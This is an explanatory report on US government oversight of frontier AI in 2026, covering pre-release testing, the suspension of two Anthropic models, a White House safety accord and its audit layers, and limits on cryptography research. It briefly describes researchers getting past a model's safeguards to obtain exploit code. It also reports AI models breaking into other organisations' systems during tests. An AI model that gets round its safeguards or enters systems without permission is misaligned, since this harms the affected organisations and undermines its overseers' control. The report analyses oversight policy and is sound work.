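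## The White House accord and government testing before release

In 2026 the Trump administration also pressed AI companies on safety without buying from them or owning their shares. Congress had passed no law for licensing AI models, so the administration relied on invitations, export controls and signed promises.

### Early access for the government

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining such models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The public might wait longer,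 because the 30 days come before a limited early release.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify. The order bases this decision on a classified test of cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that test.

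The leading companies agreed to a framework at the White House in early August, but the administration kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk, and that officials had not clearly defined either term. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Developers of open-weight models would therefore avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval.

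The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. A company one month ahead of its nearest rival would lose its whole lead if the government reviewed only that company's model. If the government reviewed both companies' models for the same length of time, their order would not change, and each would have a month for testing that competition might otherwise have prevented. Only foreign developers and those outside the framework would gain ground.

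The framework may also restrict companies' internal use of a model before outsiders have examined it. Nolan cites a report that models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with limits on employees' access. But officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, so staff might already have used them for months before the review.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

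Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

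The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so any who worked on safeguards would have lost access to the model they were supposed to fix.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models already on sale, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the fault, but it named the other models, which makes its claim easier to check.

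The Commerce Department never published the order. Its legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. They had often done this for chip sales to China, but never with an order this broad.

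The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department's letter cited the company's commitments as the basis for lifting the controls and reserved the right to reimpose them.

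This is unusually direct evidence of a government getting a frontier company to do specific safety work. But the gain in safety was probably small if weaker models could already do what the classifier blocked. The classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch, so the June order cannot explain that increase. The added staff came from other teams, and Anthropic did not say whether any of them had been doing other safety work.

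The episode could also discourage people from reporting faults, since one report helped take a product off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a common scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards. Each method would be rated on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A government using the scale could still suspend a model, but companies would have a better idea of what might lead to that.

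### Whether this is licensing

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not "become the long-term default". By 8 July the administration had cleared the models for general release.

The June order rules out a mandatory licence. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the framework is nevertheless voluntary "in name only". The government chooses the standard, influences who gets early access and has shown that it can remove a model from sale. A company that has just seen a rival lose a model this way is unlikely to treat a request as optional. The Center opposes the administration, but critics on the right reached the same conclusion.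 The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan much the same.

For a company planning a release, export controls and government requests differ fairly little from licensing in practice. A real licensing system could refuse any model, whereas the government used export controls against one company and made a request to another. Just Security also argues that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no basis in a statute. But export controls have a statutory basis, and a company may lose weeks of sales before a judge rules.

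Anthropic and Conner both accept that the government should sometimes be able to block a dangerous model. They object to the lack of published rules, which also affects how much a company will spend on safety. For example, a 19-day suspension that cost a company $20 million a day would cost $380 million in total. If $30 million of extra safeguards reduced the chance of a suspension from 20 to 5 per cent, they would save $57 million on average and be worth buying. If officials acted so unpredictably that the chance fell only to 15 per cent, the safeguards would save $19 million on average, less than they cost, and the company would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

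### What the six companies promised

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord had a wider purpose than the June order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the White House's December statement names SpaceX in its place. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

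The accord followed incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had reported four cases, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The companies therefore had reasons besides the accord to tighten their controls that autumn.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the AI task force that oversees the accord. One of his deputies is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic. When the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, it had 120 days to advise on policy (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also commissioned a study of cyberattacks, biological dangers and control of AI models. On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on dates for promises that had none (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

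| Layer | What the company promises | Date | What some signatories already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
| Checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix faults | 31 December 2026 | Safety teams, though reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI |
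| Outside auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 | Outside testing at several companies, and a commitment to audits at Anthropic |
| Board committee | Receive reports and see that the company fixes faults | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | A safety committee at OpenAI |

Internal controls require a company to pay for staff, software and computing power to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop the models entering other systems without permission. The existing safety frameworks covered some of these dangers. The roadmap is the only item on the December list that companies must announce publicly, and they write the minimum standards themselves. A company could therefore meet the January deadline by adopting rules it already follows or, if it is careless, by setting the minimum very low.

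The September wording calls for people who test whether the controls work, as internal auditors check a bank's accounts. The December wording calls only for an internal team "to monitor model safety". A company could argue that its existing safety team meets that description, even if the same people design the controls and judge them.

A separate team would also need managers who listen to its warnings. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

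The outside auditor could be the largest change, because checking how a company controls all its models is a much broader job than testing a model before release. The company chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid offending it. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline.

An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press that the stated problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR.

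The board committee mostly requires directors' time. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release. This goes further than the accord, which calls for a committee that receives reports and ensures the company fixes faults. The companies have promised only to "aim" for a first meeting by the end of January.

Money is unlikely to be an obstacle for the richest signatories. If the checking team and the auditor together cost Anthropic $40 million a year, that would equal about 14 hours of its 2026 spending on compute and infrastructure. Finding enough people could be harder. If each of the six companies needed 20 people for its team and 20 more at its auditor, the accord would require 240 people, roughly twice the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. Many would probably come from groups such as METR or from the companies' existing safety teams, which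 would leave those teams with fewer people to do safety work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord carries no penalties for missing its deadlines. Gan's model of the race suggests that it will not slow the companies down. Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

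A promise can still gain some legal force. If a company told investors it had an independent auditor when it did not, they might sue it for misleading them. This risk matters most to a company selling shares to the public, such as Anthropic.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

The best evidence on whether such promises work comes from an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments on AI, which President Biden's White House persuaded 15 companies to make in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 items, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults. They then looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

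Two researchers separately scored each of the resulting 480 items as 1 or 0. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For example, it is hard to decide whether a company has "empowered" its safety team.

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 83 per cent. Google scored 80, Meta 67 and Nvidia 50, and Apple scored lowest, at 13. xAI had not signed the accord. The average is somewhat inflated because companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images even if their models did not produce any. Without the four labelling items, it falls to about 46 per cent.

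Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme to detect disloyal insiders. The average for helping outsiders to report faults was 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

A score of 0 means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for low scores on fault reporting, since a company that offers rewards for finding faults normally wants people to know about the rewards. The security scores are also low partly because most of the companies asked to protect model weights did not develop models.

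The scores do not show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of what looks like compliance would have happened anyway. They recommend that companies report what they did because of a commitment, which would help to distinguish it from what they would have done anyway.

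### What is different in 2026

The new promises are easier to check, because an outsider can establish whether a company has hired an auditor much more easily than whether it has advanced safety research. The accord also covers fewer companies, with dates and a task force to ask about them. This meets two recommendations from the 2023 study, that commitments should be precise and suit the companies that make them.

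The accord is weaker on the third recommendation, that the public should be able to verify the results. Under its terms as reported, the auditors give their findings to the board, so by February people may know that all six companies have auditors but not what any of them found.

The four layers Mascellino describes do not include protecting model weights, the weakest area in the 2023 study. An auditor could still examine weight protection, but a company that wanted a narrow audit could leave it out.

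Companies also have more reason to fear the government than they did in 2023, because they have seen it withdraw a model. Nothing ties the accord to export controls, but a company might expect gentler treatment if it met the deadlines. But the president has praised self-policing, so companies may doubt that anyone will punish them for a late audit.

The accord could make the most difference at the companies that had done the least before it. Anthropic had already committed to outside audits, so its hiring an auditor in December would be weak evidence that the accord changed its plans. A working safety team and an independent auditor at Musk's company would be much better evidence of the accord's effect. The accord also allows for its measures to become law later, and companies that have already paid for them would have less reason to oppose that, especially if a law imposed the same costs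 on their competitors.

### What companies tell the government

The government gets most of the new information through the June order. In 2024 only two companies were credited with sharing non-public information with the government, but by August 2026 Google, Meta and Nvidia had also agreed to the framework for early access. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials can share the software vulnerabilities they find and decide which to fix first.

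Anthropic's promises to the government go further. It will notify officials of significant ways around its safeguards and let them test the fixes. It will also give them its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and its technical staff will work with government testers. It has promised a "significant" amount of computing power for government tests and research but gave no figure. If that computing power were taken from Anthropic's own safety research, the total amount of safety work might not rise.

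The government shares much less with companies in return. The order lets officials share the results of their classified tests "as appropriate". The government's letter in June gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence. Engineers will struggle to fix a fault if nobody is allowed to describe it to them. Security clearances would help, but companies employ many foreign researchers, who would find them hard to get.

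Secrecy also affects other governments. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House's 17-day request to keep new models from British testers suggests that it may.

### What companies can tell one another

The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They can probably exchange testing methods and warnings about new attacks without much legal risk. American antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to agreements that would slow a race, because it restricts deals in which competitors limit what they sell. If three companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a customer or a rival could argue that they had agreed not to compete.

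A voluntary accord cannot exempt companies from antitrust law. One possible route is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-approved agreement for national defence, but the accord, as reported, does not use it. Sharing testing methods therefore carries less legal risk for companies than agreeing when to release an AI model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a slowdown depends on each company knowing that the other has slowed down too.

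### The cryptography findings

By December the government was also trying to limit research itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency.

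The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. It also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and it did not announce a pause. Two days earlier the White House had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports.

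The NSA has a conflict of interest because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It might want to keep a weakness secret for longer than a bank using the flawed method would like. But publishing an attack before there is a replacement for the method would help criminals first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories will probably make the same discoveries.

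How long secrecy helps depends on how soon a foreign laboratory finds the same weakness. Suppose one will find it in a year. If the companies privately warn software makers now, the makers have 12 months to replace the flawed method before the laboratory can exploit it. If only a small team knows for the first nine months, the makers have three months. Restricting knowledge to a small team could also exclude the companies' own safety staff, who need to know something about the weaknesses to stop a model from helping people exploit them.
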